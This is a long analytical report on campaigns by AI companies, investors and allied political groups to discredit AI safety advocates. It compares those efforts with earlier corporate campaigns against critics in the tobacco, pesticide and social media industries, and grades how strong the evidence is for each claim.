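# Industry campaigns against AI safety advocates

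## Who is fighting over AI rules, and what counts as a campaign to discredit?

Since 2023, researchers and campaigners who fear serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence have pressed governments, especially in the United States, to regulate the companies that build it. Several of those companies, their investors and allied political groups have fought the proposals. Most of this contest is normal politics, such as testimony, advertising, meetings with legislators and donations to candidates. But some opponents have attacked the advocates themselves, questioning who pays them, whether they are honest and whether their words lead to violence.

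An AI safety advocate is a person or organisation that argues publicly for rules or restraint to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. Advocates supported two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, that require transparency and reporting from AI developers. Illinois's SB 315 adds mandatory third-party audits, as Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* noted. Some advocates want courts to hold developers liable for damage their systems cause. Others want to halt development of the most powerful systems until someone can show that they are safe.

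### The advocates and their opponents

Five organisations repeatedly come up as targets. Encode is an advocacy group that campaigns for AI legislation, and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, often speaks for it publicly. The Midas Project describes itself as a watchdog that monitors AI companies and counters "corporate propaganda", and publishes investigations under the name Model Republic. According to Newstalk ZB, a New Zealand broadcaster, the Future of Life Institute has campaigned for industry and regulators to treat AI as an existential risk to humanity. METR is a research nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. PauseAI campaigns for a pause in AI development.

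Many AI safety groups get funding from donors linked to effective altruism (EA), a movement that seeks to do the most good with given resources. The groups' opponents often use the movement's name as an accusation in itself, much as they use "doomer", a mostly derogatory word for someone who thinks AI may cause catastrophe.

The other side includes OpenAI, whose policy staff work under Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, has long argued against state AI laws. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and a16z fund Leading the Future, a political spending network. Fortune (2025) reported that the network promised at its launch to oppose "policies that stifle innovation" and the people who support them. Nathan Leamer runs the network's nonprofit arm, Build American AI, and the newsletter Nonzero observed that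 one of his duties seems to be making influential critics of AI look bad.

Innovation Council Action is a separate group that favours deregulation and is close to the Trump administration. It launched in March 2026 and pledged to spend $100 million on that year's elections. Hashim (2026), in *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm*, found that the group set up a political committee and then dissolved it without raising or spending any money. A company filing in Utah lists three directors, two of them senior executives at Craft Ventures, the investment firm founded by Trump adviser David Sacks. Craft replied that it does not donate to the group and is not involved in it, and that its employees may sit on nonprofit boards in a personal capacity.

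The AI industry is divided over AI rules. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, has given millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First, a network that favours tighter rules and opposes Leading the Future. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic stipulated that the money could not go to elections, but that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million of his own.

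OpenAI's position has also changed. In spring 2026 it dropped its support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. By September, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) was calling for mandatory national testing, independent assessment and incident reporting. It listed SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 among the laws OpenAI had supported. The American Innovators Network, another group backed by a16z, opposed the RAISE Act and SB 315. "Industry campaign" is therefore a loose phrase, and each case requires checking which company, investor or group it refers to.

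### Nonprofits, super PACs and contractors

How much the public can learn about a group's donors depends on its legal form. American charities are called 501(c)(3) organisations, after a section of the tax code. Their donors can deduct gifts from taxable income, and in return the charity may do only limited lobbying and may not support or oppose candidates. The Midas Project is a 501(c)(3). A 501(c)(4) is a nonprofit that may lobby without limit and may spend on elections as long as that is not its main activity. It does not have to make its donors public, which is why people call its political spending "dark money". Build American AI and Innovation Council Action are both 501(c)(4)s.

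A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. It must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission, but when a 501(c)(4) nonprofit gives to a super PAC, the public filing names the nonprofit and not the nonprofit's own donors. Safety groups do this too. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* found that Public First Action, a pro-safety 501(c)(4), had passed at least $5.5 million from anonymous donors to super PACs while campaigning for AI companies to be more transparent.

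The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62* reported that Zac Moffatt, who leads the super PAC Leading the Future with the Democratic operative Josh Vlasto, is also chief executive of Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm. Novus Public Affairs, a smaller public relations firm, lists Targeted Victory as a client. A super PAC must report what it pays a vendor, but generally not what the vendor then pays others. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) concluded that this layering gives the people at the top plausible deniability, but also means they may be telling the truth when they deny knowing about a contractor's tricks.

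Such contractors can supply astroturfing: making a paid or centrally organised campaign look like spontaneous public opinion. The word puns on a brand of artificial grass. Fournier, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Astroturfing and Fake Authenticity*, trace it to the US senator Lloyd Bentsen, who in 1985 received a flood of letters against a tax on alcohol and remarked that a Texan can tell grass roots from Astroturf. (They allow that the story may not be accurate.)

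Campaigns on social media usually use sock puppets, accounts whose operators pretend to be unconnected people. A false-flag account is a sock puppet that poses as a member of the opposing side to discredit it. The newsletter Obsolete describes two accounts that the journalist Taylor Lorenz and The Midas Project's director, Tyler Johnston, linked to Build American AI. One, "Doomers are dumb", mocked safety advocates. The other, "John Doomer", pretended to be a safety advocate and posted a picture of an assault rifle.

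### Argument, lobbying and discrediting

Much of the confusion about these campaigns comes from using one name for very different activities. For example, someone who claims that existing liability law already deters careless AI developers, and that new statutes would therefore add cost but little safety, is disputing the advocates' argument. Whether that claim is right depends on facts about courts and companies, not on whether the advocates are honest.

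Ordinary lobbying is the attempt to get a bill passed, changed or stopped. In 2025 Leading the Future and Build American AI ran a $10 million campaign for preemption, meaning a federal law or rule that overrides state AI laws. OpenAI has lobbied state by state for similar statutes that Congress could later copy, a plan Lehane calls "reverse federalism". Encode also lobbies. None of this requires commenting on an opponent's character, even if one dislikes the aims or the amount of money spent.

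Discrediting means attacking an advocate's honesty, funding or safety to weaken their argument. For example, Sacks, then the White House "AI czar", attacked advocates' funding when he blamed public hostility to AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" with $1 billion behind it (Roytburg, 2025, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*).

John Sherman, a former broadcast journalist who hosts a podcast on AI risk, suggested on the podcast that people would burn down data centres if they understood the danger. The Wire by Acutus, an anonymous news site, ran an article about the remark. According to Johnston, in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, the article named the clients of Sherman's unrelated video business and reported that Acutus had contacted each one to ask whether it would keep working with him. Quoting the remark was fair, since a public figure's words about arson are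 news. But contacting the clients could only make Sherman lose work, and could not help readers judge whether AI is dangerous. Opposition research means gathering damaging information about an opponent, for use in public or in private lobbying, and the client list is a small example of it.

A rough test is to remove everything about the person and see how much of the argument against the proposal is left, though this does not settle every case.

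A true report on an advocate's donors can still be used to discredit the advocate if the money is irrelevant to the point at issue. Funding is relevant when an advocate claims to be independent, or when a legislator has only the advocate's word to go on. Few would call Transformer's article on Public First Action a smear. It is accurate as far as anyone has shown, it concerns a group that asks others for openness, and it proposes that the group disclose its donors. But using the same $5.5 million to argue that third-party audits of AI companies are a bad idea would be discrediting, even though the figure is true, because the money has no bearing on whether an audit would catch a dangerous model. The same standard has to apply to reports on who funds Leading the Future, which are also attacks on an opponent's funding.

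The charge of regulatory capture is harder to classify because it usually combines an argument about a rule with an attack on its supporters' motives. Regulatory capture means that a regulated company shapes rules for its own benefit, for example to burden smaller rivals. Sacks made the charge in autumn 2026 against AI companies that had asked the government to coordinate a slowdown. When the charge predicts what a rule would do, one can check it against the text. Lehane's proposal, for instance, would confine the duties to a handful of well-resourced laboratories and spare start-ups. The charge becomes an attack on motive when speakers use it to assume that anyone who favours the rule must be serving a large company.

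Secrecy is a separate matter again. In February 2026 a cluster of right-wing influencers posted very similar attacks on a Florida bill to regulate large data centres, all within 27 hours and ending the night before a committee vote. Johnston, in *Another AI bill, another suspiciously coordinated influencer campaign*, suspected that someone had paid for the posts. If so, it was astroturfing, and it deceived the public about who was speaking. But the posts attacked the bill and no advocate, so it was lobbying in disguise. (The committee passed the bill 24 to 1.)

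Even careful observers group attempts to discredit people with ordinary arguments. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, sorted thousands of posts on X into nine "lines of attack" on AI safety. One was that effective altruism is a "doomer cult", which is plainly discrediting. Another was that existing liability laws can substitute for regulation, which is an ordinary argument. Counting both together overstates how much of the backlash was aimed at people.

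### How strong is the evidence?

This report grades claims about who was behind a campaign by the evidence for them. A claim is documented if records or an admission show it, circumstantial if someone infers it from indirect links such as matching client lists or near-identical posts, and alleged if someone asserts it without published proof.

Each claim gets its own grade, because the strength of the evidence can vary within a single case. After Johnston's article on Acutus appeared, Leading the Future stated that a third-party vendor had apparently used the platform without the group's knowledge, and that it had ended the engagement, so the vendor's use of the site is documented. The evidence that Novus ran the site is circumstantial. The firm's president shared the site's articles and appeared in one as a source, and the site's subjects overlap with the firm's client list. The evidence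 that OpenAI as a company paid for any of it is weaker still. Landymore's *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists* calls those links "circumstantial yet eyebrow-raising", which seems about right.

A claim supported only by motive gets the lowest grade. In the Florida case, Johnston named Nvidia as a likely suspect because it sells the chips that data centres need. But Johnston acknowledged that many other firms also stood to gain, and a firm's interest in the outcome does not show that it paid anyone.

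OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) stated that the company had made no donations to any super PAC and did not direct Leading the Future. A month earlier, Leamer had texted a reporter that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them", as Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* revealed. Leading the Future and OpenAI both deny that the company is a funder. Leamer may have meant OpenAI's president, Brockman, whose own donations to the network are documented. Without a record of a payment from OpenAI, the claim that the company funds the network remains circumstantial.

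The Midas Project, which is itself involved in the dispute, has done much of the investigative work on these campaigns. According to an early funding application, Johnston was its only full-time employee, and it had run since the summer on less than $25,000. One of its first campaigns was a petition against OpenAI, which later subpoenaed it for documents or testimony in a lawsuit to which it was not a party. Johnston also reports being targeted by an anonymous account run by the same political network. The organisation refuses money from the companies it monitors and from their leaders. That rule does not cover the foundations that fund much AI safety advocacy, though the group says it may decline any gift that could compromise it.

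All of this is a reason to separate what Johnston observed from what Johnston concluded, though it doesn't make the findings false. The observations have held up well. Anyone with a web browser could inspect the Acutus code, and Build American AI later admitted that an outside vendor was behind several of the sock puppets that Johnston and Lorenz had exposed. The conclusions sometimes go beyond the evidence. The Acutus article's headline described the site as apparently funded by "OpenAI's super PAC", while the text below it used the more cautious "If I'm right". The September 2026 study of posts on X began with keyword searches for accounts that were already spreading the attacks, so it can identify the loudest of those accounts but can't measure how much of the public's distrust of safety groups the industry created. Johnston also concedes that some of these accounts had no known industry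 ties.

Others have independently reported on parts of the same subject. Lorenz learned of a Build American AI influencer campaign because its organisers offered her money to join it. Sledge worked from federal election filings and Hashim from company records. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) draws on more than 300 online video ad campaigns. Where a claim rests on Model Republic alone, it is sensible to accept what a reader could check in the code, the posts or the filings, and to treat any claim about who paid as a lead until a record or an admission confirms it.

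## How did earlier industries go after their critics?

Companies attacked their critics long before there was an AI industry. Lawsuits forced tobacco and pesticide companies to make internal papers public, including some planning notes, so readers can compare what a company planned with what it did. In most AI cases, outsiders have to infer who ordered what.

### Tobacco companies and health researchers

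In 1939, two surgeons published a paper linking smoking to lung cancer, and research in a leading American medical journal confirmed the link in 1950, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. Tobacco companies privately accepted the findings, as Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) recount in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, a comparison of technology companies with tobacco companies. But they hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton and in 1954 ran a full-page "Frank Statement" in more than 400 newspapers, publicly promising to put people's health before every other business consideration. They also set up a research body, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, which gave hundreds of millions of dollars to university scientists. Lawyers usually picked the projects, rejecting proposals that conceded smoking was dangerous and looking for ones that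 blamed lung cancer on something else, such as keeping pet birds.

The tobacco industry tried to discredit scientists who would not cooperate with it. Stanton Glantz, a cardiology professor at the University of California, studied second-hand smoke and the industry's lobbying. Landman's *How Big Tobacco Deals with Adverse Research -- and Researchers* summarises a case study of how the industry used third parties between 1988 and 1998 to disparage Glantz to his superiors and portray him publicly as an unqualified extremist. Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds also worked with politicians to get a ban on funding for Glantz into a federal spending resolution.

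Whistleblowers and litigation exposed all this. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* notes that a 1998 legal settlement dissolved the Council and two sister bodies, and that a 2006 court ruling barred US tobacco companies from rebuilding them. The settlement came 44 years after the Frank Statement.

The attacks continued after the settlement. *They try to suppress us, but we should be louder* (Matthes, Alebshehy and Gilmore, 2023) reports interviews with 29 tobacco control advocates and researchers around the world, who described media attacks, legal threats, freedom-of-information requests and death threats. These are the targets' own accounts, and people often can't tell who sent an anonymous threat. A wider review, *Intimidation against advocates and researchers in the tobacco, alcohol and ultra-processed food* sectors, found public discrediting in half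 of its 64 sources, more than any other form of intimidation. Opponents had called researchers "extremists", "zealots" and "prohibitionists", and breastfeeding advocates the "breastapo".

### Syngenta and Tyrone Hayes

Syngenta, a Swiss pesticide company, ran the best-documented campaign against a single person, the Berkeley biologist Tyrone Hayes. Hayes had studied the weedkiller atrazine for Novartis, whose agrochemical business later became part of Syngenta. Hayes says Novartis refused to let him publish results it disliked, so he repeated the work with other funding and reported that atrazine made frogs hermaphroditic.

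Syngenta's public relations team listed four goals, the first of which was "discredit Hayes", according to a New Yorker article by Rachel Aviv that the Cornucopia Institute reposted. In 2005 the communications manager, Sherry Ford, wrote down ways to do it. Aviv quotes several from Ford's notes: ask journals to retract his papers, "set trap to entice him to sue", "investigate funding", and "investigate wife". Ford also ranked the options by risk, according to Environmental Health News.

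Retellings of the Hayes case often confuse what Syngenta considered with what it did. The company did commission a psychological profile of Hayes. According to the original investigation, reposted by GMWatch, a consultant's 2006 memos proposed sending trained critics to his talks, sometimes with a video camera, and Hayes later confirmed that they came. Syngenta only "explored" buying his name as an internet search term, so that people who looked him up would land on its own material. The published accounts do not establish that anyone investigated his wife.

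Besides targeting Hayes, Syngenta hired a detective agency to investigate scientists on a federal advisory panel and paid "third-party allies" to pose as independent supporters, according to a summary by the Society of Environmental Journalists. Syngenta also kept a list of 130 people and groups it could call on as experts without disclosing their ties to the company.

The papers became public through a lawsuit in which fifteen Illinois water providers sought at least $350 million from Syngenta to pay for filtering atrazine out of drinking water. The company settled in 2012, and a county court unsealed the papers at the request of 100Reporters, a nonprofit newsroom. Syngenta argued that the plaintiffs' demands would in effect have banned a product that farmers had relied on for fifty years. The prospect of a ban may explain why the company fought so hard, but it does not explain the psychological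 profile.

Hayes also behaved badly. His e-mails to Syngenta led to an ethics complaint, which Scientific American covered in *E-mails on health effects of herbicide draw on rapper's lexicon*. Discover's *From the Annals of the Science Wars* suggests that his lewd replies prompted the company to redouble its efforts. It was reasonable for reporters to cover the e-mails, but they had no bearing on what atrazine does to frogs.

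### Monsanto and the cancer agency

In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified glyphosate as a probable carcinogen. Glyphosate is the active ingredient in Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup. *The disinformation playbook*, a survey of corporate interference in science, reports that Monsanto feared stricter rules and went after the scientists who had sat on the IARC panel. The company used open-records laws to demand their documents, including records of their deliberations, and worked with members of the US Congress to threaten IARC's American funding.

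Open-records requests are legal, and a company has good reason to ask how an agency decided that the company's main product was a likely cause of cancer. The funding threat is harder to defend because it would have punished the agency whether or not its reasoning was sound.

A French research group accused Monsanto of trying to discredit its study of genetically modified crops, a study that regulators and many academics also criticised. *Strategic science translation in emerging science* reports that the accusation remained unproven until Monsanto's internal e-mails became public in 2017. A law firm representing cancer patients who had sued over Roundup had persuaded a judge to release them. This report therefore classifies the accusation as documented rather than alleged.

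### Facebook and X

Technology companies used these methods well before the fight over AI. In 2011, Facebook hired a public relations firm to plant stories about Google's privacy practices, according to Fortune (2022). In 2018, it was using Definers Public Affairs, a Republican opposition research firm, against its own critics. The Hill's *Facebook-paid firm linked company critics to Soros* reported that Definers gave journalists documents that summer portraying the financier George Soros as the force behind criticism of Facebook. The insinuation was uglier because Soros was also a frequent subject of antisemitic conspiracy theories. Opponents of AI safety groups now use a similar method when they point to a rich donor and let the audience conclude that the critics are hired.

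The New York Times exposed the work in November 2018, and Facebook dropped the firm within days. Mark Zuckerberg said he had not known of the firm's tactics until he read the article (Fleishman, 2018, *Facebook Fires PR Firm That Tried Linking the Social Network's Opponents to Soros*). Facebook's communications chief, Elliot Schrage, took the blame for approving the contract. Zuckerberg's denial may well be true, as may those of the AI groups that say they did not know what their contractors did.

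Four years later Facebook's parent company, Meta, was paying Targeted Victory, whose chief executive now co-leads Leading the Future, to turn Americans against TikTok. The Washington Post obtained the firm's e-mails and reported on the campaign in a story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Facebook paid a GOP consulting firm to malign TikTok* (2022). One director wrote that the firm should "get the message out" that TikTok was the real threat while Meta was "the current punching bag". Staff circulated a document called "Bad TikTok Clips" and urged local operatives to push its stories to regional media. One story was about a "Slap a Teacher" challenge that never existed on TikTok and was a rumour that had started on Facebook. The firm also helped arrange a letter in the Denver Post from a "concerned" new parent, praising the state's attorney general for joining an investigation of TikTok.

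Meta's spokesman did not deny the campaign and said that all platforms should face scrutiny in proportion to their growth. Some of the e-mails raised reasonable questions about TikTok's Chinese ownership. The campaign targeted a rival company rather than a critic, so it is a stronger precedent for planted articles and hidden sponsors than for attacks on advocates.

X Corp., Elon Musk's social media company, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had published reports on hate speech on the platform. X claimed that the reports drove away advertisers and cost it at least tens of millions of dollars. The suit was over how the group had collected its data, mainly for breaking the site's terms of service by "scraping", or copying posts automatically. The group had used Twitter's own search tool to gather 9,615 public posts from ten accounts. X did not sue for defamation, which would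 have put the accuracy of the reports at issue.

In March 2024 Judge Charles Breyer threw the case out under California's law against SLAPPs (strategic lawsuits against public participation), which lets defendants quickly end suits that target speech on public issues. "This case is about punishing the defendants for their speech," he wrote, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Judge dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against anti-hate watchdog on free-speech grounds* (2024). He also refused to let X rewrite its contract claim because he was concerned that X wanted to run up the group's legal costs.

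In *Court Says Twitter Misused Litigation to Punish Defendants for Their Speech*, Eric Goldman welcomes the result but doubts part of the analysis of damages, and suspects that another judge with slightly different facts might rule the other way. X appealed, arguing that its claims concern data security and not speech, according to MediaPost's *Hate Speech Researchers Fight Musk Bid To Revive Suit*. The appeals court heard the case on 30 September 2026 and has yet to rule, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate*. The judges seemed sceptical of X, and one doubted that the defendants could be liable for publishing true information, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. The Center for Countering Digital Hate won in the lower court but has spent more than three years defending the suit.

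### Which of these tactics have reached AI?

*The science of spin* (Goldberg and Vandenberg, 2021) gives the fullest list of tactics for manufacturing doubt. It identifies 28, drawn from books, journalism and legal records on tobacco, coal, sugar, Syngenta and a group of scientists around the Marshall Institute, a think tank that played down climate change. All five groups used five of the tactics: attacking the design of unwelcome studies, recruiting reputable supporters, misrepresenting data, using exaggerated language and influencing government. The study found scientific or personal attacks on opponents in only two of the groups.

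The list is useful for knowing what to look for, but using these tactics doesn't prove that a company has done wrong. Goldberg and Vandenberg chose organisations that were already notorious, so they cannot say how often honest companies do the same things. They argue that the five shared tactics are the most effective, but the fact that every organisation used them doesn't show this. They warn that some of the 28 tactics have legitimate uses, and that a gap in their table may only mean that no document has surfaced. The list has no separate entry for election spending, for which Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, is a closer model.

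The table below sets the methods aimed at critics, along with two that work by buying or faking support, against the AI cases.

| Method | Earlier case | AI case |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking a critic's funding | Definers on Soros; Syngenta's plan to investigate Hayes's funding | David Sacks's "Doomer Industrial Complex" remarks |
| Legal demands for a critic's papers | Monsanto's requests to IARC scientists | OpenAI's subpoena of The Midas Project (purpose disputed) |
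| Hiding who is speaking | Syngenta's paid allies; Targeted Victory's letters | Sock puppets run by a Build American AI vendor (admitted); the Acutus news site (operator circumstantial) |
| Pressure through employers or clients | Tobacco companies and Glantz's superiors | Acutus contacting John Sherman's clients |
| Paying for friendly research | Council for Tobacco Research | Company grants to academics (documented, but not the motive) |
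| Suing over published research | X Corp. | None known |
| Cutting off public research money | Glantz; IARC | None known |
| Detectives and psychological profiles | Syngenta | None known |

The empty cells don't prove that the AI industry never used those methods. Syngenta's profile of Hayes was secret until a court unsealed it years later, and no lawsuit has yet produced anything like Ford's notebook from an AI company. But it would be unfair to assume that one exists. So far, the record on the AI industry includes several of the milder methods and none of the worst.

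### How far does the tobacco comparison hold?

Abdalla and Abdalla make the most direct comparison with tobacco, though they write about research funding rather than attacks on critics. They argue that technology companies' grants can serve the same four purposes as tobacco companies' did: improving the company's image, influencing universities, steering researchers' questions and finding friendly academics. They count OpenAI among the technology companies. Among computer scientists at four leading universities who had published on AI ethics and whose funding they could trace, 58% had received money directly from large technology companies.

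The 58% figure for ethics researchers rests on 19 people out of 33. Abdalla and Abdalla's own tables show the same rate for AI faculty in general, at 48 out of 83. Companies therefore funded ethics researchers about as often as others in the field, and the figure is not evidence that they singled out potential critics. Abdalla and Abdalla do not claim that companies did this. They say that only litigation revealed the tobacco industry's intentions, that nothing comparable exists for technology companies, and that funding can bias research without anyone intending it. They also admit that they chose tobacco partly for the "negative gut reaction" it provokes. Advocates who call AI companies "the new tobacco" benefit from the same reaction and have less evidence for the comparison.

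The comparison is weakest on the science. Tobacco companies disputed findings that their products were already killing customers, and they knew the findings were right. Forecasts that AI may cause a catastrophe are judgements about systems that mostly do not exist yet, and informed people disagree widely about them. Goldberg and Vandenberg define manufactured doubt as the deliberate misrepresentation of "knowable facts". By that definition, someone who says the catastrophe forecasts are wrong is not manufacturing doubt, even if an AI company pays their salary. Anthropic and OpenAI also discuss the general worry in public and ask for some regulation, so the industry is not hiding it as tobacco companies did. Concealing a dangerous test result or misstating what a bill requires could fit the definition.

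Glyphosate is a closer match because experts really were divided about its danger, as they are about AI. *Assessment of Glyphosate Impact on the Agrofood Ecosystem* describes how German, European and American regulators all found, contrary to IARC, that it was unlikely to cause cancer, while critics complained that parts of the official reviews copied Monsanto's studies. One can think IARC was wrong about glyphosate and still object to Monsanto threatening IARC's budget. Likewise, whether an AI company treated its critics fairly does not depend on whether they are right about the danger.

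The anti-smoking side was right about the danger, but it also treated its own dissenters unfairly. Siegel, a researcher, had testified for smoking bans in more than 50 cities, then said that some health groups were exaggerating the evidence. According to Siegel's paper *Is the tobacco control movement misrepresenting the acute cardiovascular health effects of second-hand smoke*, fellow advocates called him a traitor, accused him of taking tobacco money and threw him off their mailing list.

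## Is AI safety advocacy the creation of a few rich donors?

The charge AI safety advocates hear most often is that a few billionaires have paid them to frighten everyone else. Siegel met similar suspicion when he questioned the evidence on second-hand smoke, and fellow campaigners assumed that tobacco companies were paying him. The charge against AI safety advocates dates from 2023. At first, critics said the donors' money gave AI companies a foothold in Congress. By 2025, the White House's AI adviser was describing the same money as a plot against the industry.

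### From congressional fellows to Humans First

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is the main foundation for the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's giving. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) retold the story as one of covert influence by an organisation with ties to OpenAI and Anthropic.

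The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places people with technical knowledge in government. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation think tank, had once sat on Horizon's advisory board. Matheny told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had informed new export controls and a forthcoming White House action on AI. The article also quoted Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, who described the arrangement as the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress". He thought it improper for fellows to work on policies in which their funder has an interest.

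Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies how the media cover technology, has spent years mapping the hundreds of think tanks, nonprofits and blogs that warn of AI catastrophe, according to Roytburg. She traces much of their funding to Moskovitz, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. She concludes that the movement is top-down and not grassroots. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* argued that effective altruists and the related "rationality" community shape the debate on AI risk, and that journalists should say so in their coverage. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German liberal think tank, went further and wrote that the discussion of existential risk "did not arise organically".

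In October 2025 David Sacks, a White House official, made the charge against Anthropic. He was replying on X to "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear", an essay by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company and its head of policy. Lee (2025), in *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*, noted that Clark was "deeply afraid" of where AI was going. Clark likened AI to "a real and mysterious creature", and according to 404 Media he asked companies to be open about what they are building and to listen to people's concerns. Sacks wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reported that Sacks also held the company mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups.

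Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Dario Amodei published a long rebuttal. Fortune (2025) reported that Reid Hoffman, a partner in a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, called the company "one of the good guys".

In November, Sacks's "Doomer Industrial Complex" post extended the charge from one company to the whole movement. He relied on Weiss-Blatt's research and on a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but 39% of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. He blamed the difference on "propaganda money".

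In spring 2026, The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* called Humans First, a group that appeals to conservatives, a fake grassroots movement and a vehicle for censorship. Sacks promoted the article on X. According to the article, two employees of the Center for AI Safety, Oliver Zhang and Arunim Agarwal, incorporated the group in California. Joe Allen, a correspondent for Steve Bannon's programme War Room, became a co-founder. Max Tegmark, a leader of the Future of Life Institute, had invited Allen to a meeting in Manhattan and then to a conference in New Orleans in January 2026, where about 90 political and civic leaders worked on a "Pro-Human AI Declaration". Its signatories include Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and the AFL-CIO, the largest American trade union federation.

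### Five claims in one accusation

These attacks differ in target and tone, but between them they make five claims:

1. A few donors supply much of the money for AI safety work.
2. The groups that receive the money hide this.
3. Without the money, hardly anyone would be worried.
4. The rules that the groups want would profit Anthropic or other large AI companies.
5. The warnings can therefore be ignored.

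One can accept the claim about donors and reject the rest. Sacks's November post went almost directly from the donors to the dismissal, but the steps in between need evidence.

### How much money is there?

The claim about donor funding is largely right. Roytburg reports that Weiss-Blatt puts total funding at more than $1 billion, with Open Philanthropy "by far" the largest source. The foundation defended its purposes in reply but did not dispute the sum. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gave a rougher figure, hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade, and described a pipeline of people who went on to jobs in AI labs, universities, think tanks and the federal government. The field is big enough to have its own academic literature, including *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, in which Campos and Schiff call it "a philanthropic ecosystem at the forefront of AI".

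The table sets these sums beside two from the other side.

| Sum | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| More than $1 billion | Up to November 2025 | Gifts by a few donors to study or reduce existential risk from AI (Weiss-Blatt's estimate, in Roytburg) |
| Hundreds of millions of dollars | Decade to April 2026 | Nonprofits and grants urging elite institutions to take the risk seriously (The Philadelphia Inquirer) |
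| More than $12 million | Up to spring 2026 | Coefficient Giving's grants to the Center for AI Safety (The Dossier) |
| $10 million | 2025 | Campaign for federal preemption by Leading the Future and Build American AI |
| $100 million | 2026 | Innovation Council Action's pledge for that year's elections |

The $1 billion covers research as well as advocacy, and some of the research money went to the industry itself, including Open Philanthropy's funding of technical safety work at OpenAI and Anthropic. If the donors gave the $1 billion over roughly ten years, it comes to about $100 million a year. Innovation Council Action pledged that much for a single election year, although the political committee it set up closed without spending anything.

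A proper comparison would also need the industry's spending on AI lobbying, which is hard to isolate. American companies must report what they spend on federal lobbying, but they report one total for all subjects, so the filings do not show how much Google or Meta spent lobbying on AI. The filings also leave out most advertising and all grants to academics. Sacks's figure of a billion is plausible, but he gave no other figure to compare it with.

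### Do the recipients hide it?

For most of the money, the answer is no. Open Philanthropy publishes its grants. *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile Founders Pledge wrote for prospective donors, refers readers to Horizon's own list of its fellows. Weiss-Blatt was able to draw her maps as an outsider, which would have been much harder if the groups had concealed their backers.

Still, publishing a list on a website does not ensure that a senator knows who is paying the person who drafted the briefing note. Stretton's objection concerns a conflict of interest, so it would stand even if every fellow openly disclosed their funder.

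Humans First is harder to defend. It presents itself as a movement of "everyday people". The Dossier says that the two founders did not mention their jobs at the Center for AI Safety and are not listed on the group's web page. If so, the group left out something its conservative audience would have wanted to know. State incorporation records could show who founded it.

The article gives less evidence for its larger claims. It says that billionaires fund Humans First, but the $12 million went to the Center for AI Safety, and the article identifies no payment from the Center or from Coefficient Giving to Humans First. On this report's scale, the evidence for the donors' role is circumstantial. The censorship charge rates only as alleged, because the article quotes no proposal by the group to restrict what an AI system may say.

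Political money is the other exception. Public First Action's anonymous $5.5 million, which Transformer uncovered, is hidden in the plain sense of the word.

### Would anyone worry without the money?

The accusation depends most on this claim, but it has the weakest evidence. Even The Dossier accepts that Bannon's and Beck's suspicion of AI may be genuine and grew out of years of their own commentary, and it says the organisers "didn't build these views".

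*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) is the fullest reply. It answers people who think AI companies talk about danger to advertise their products, distract from present harms or win favourable rules. Scott Alexander, a blogger long sympathetic to effective altruism, first argues that experts without company jobs are just as worried. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, both began warning the public in 2023, and Hinton left Google to do so. Others risked their own money to speak, such as Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, even though he could have lost $2 million in shares.

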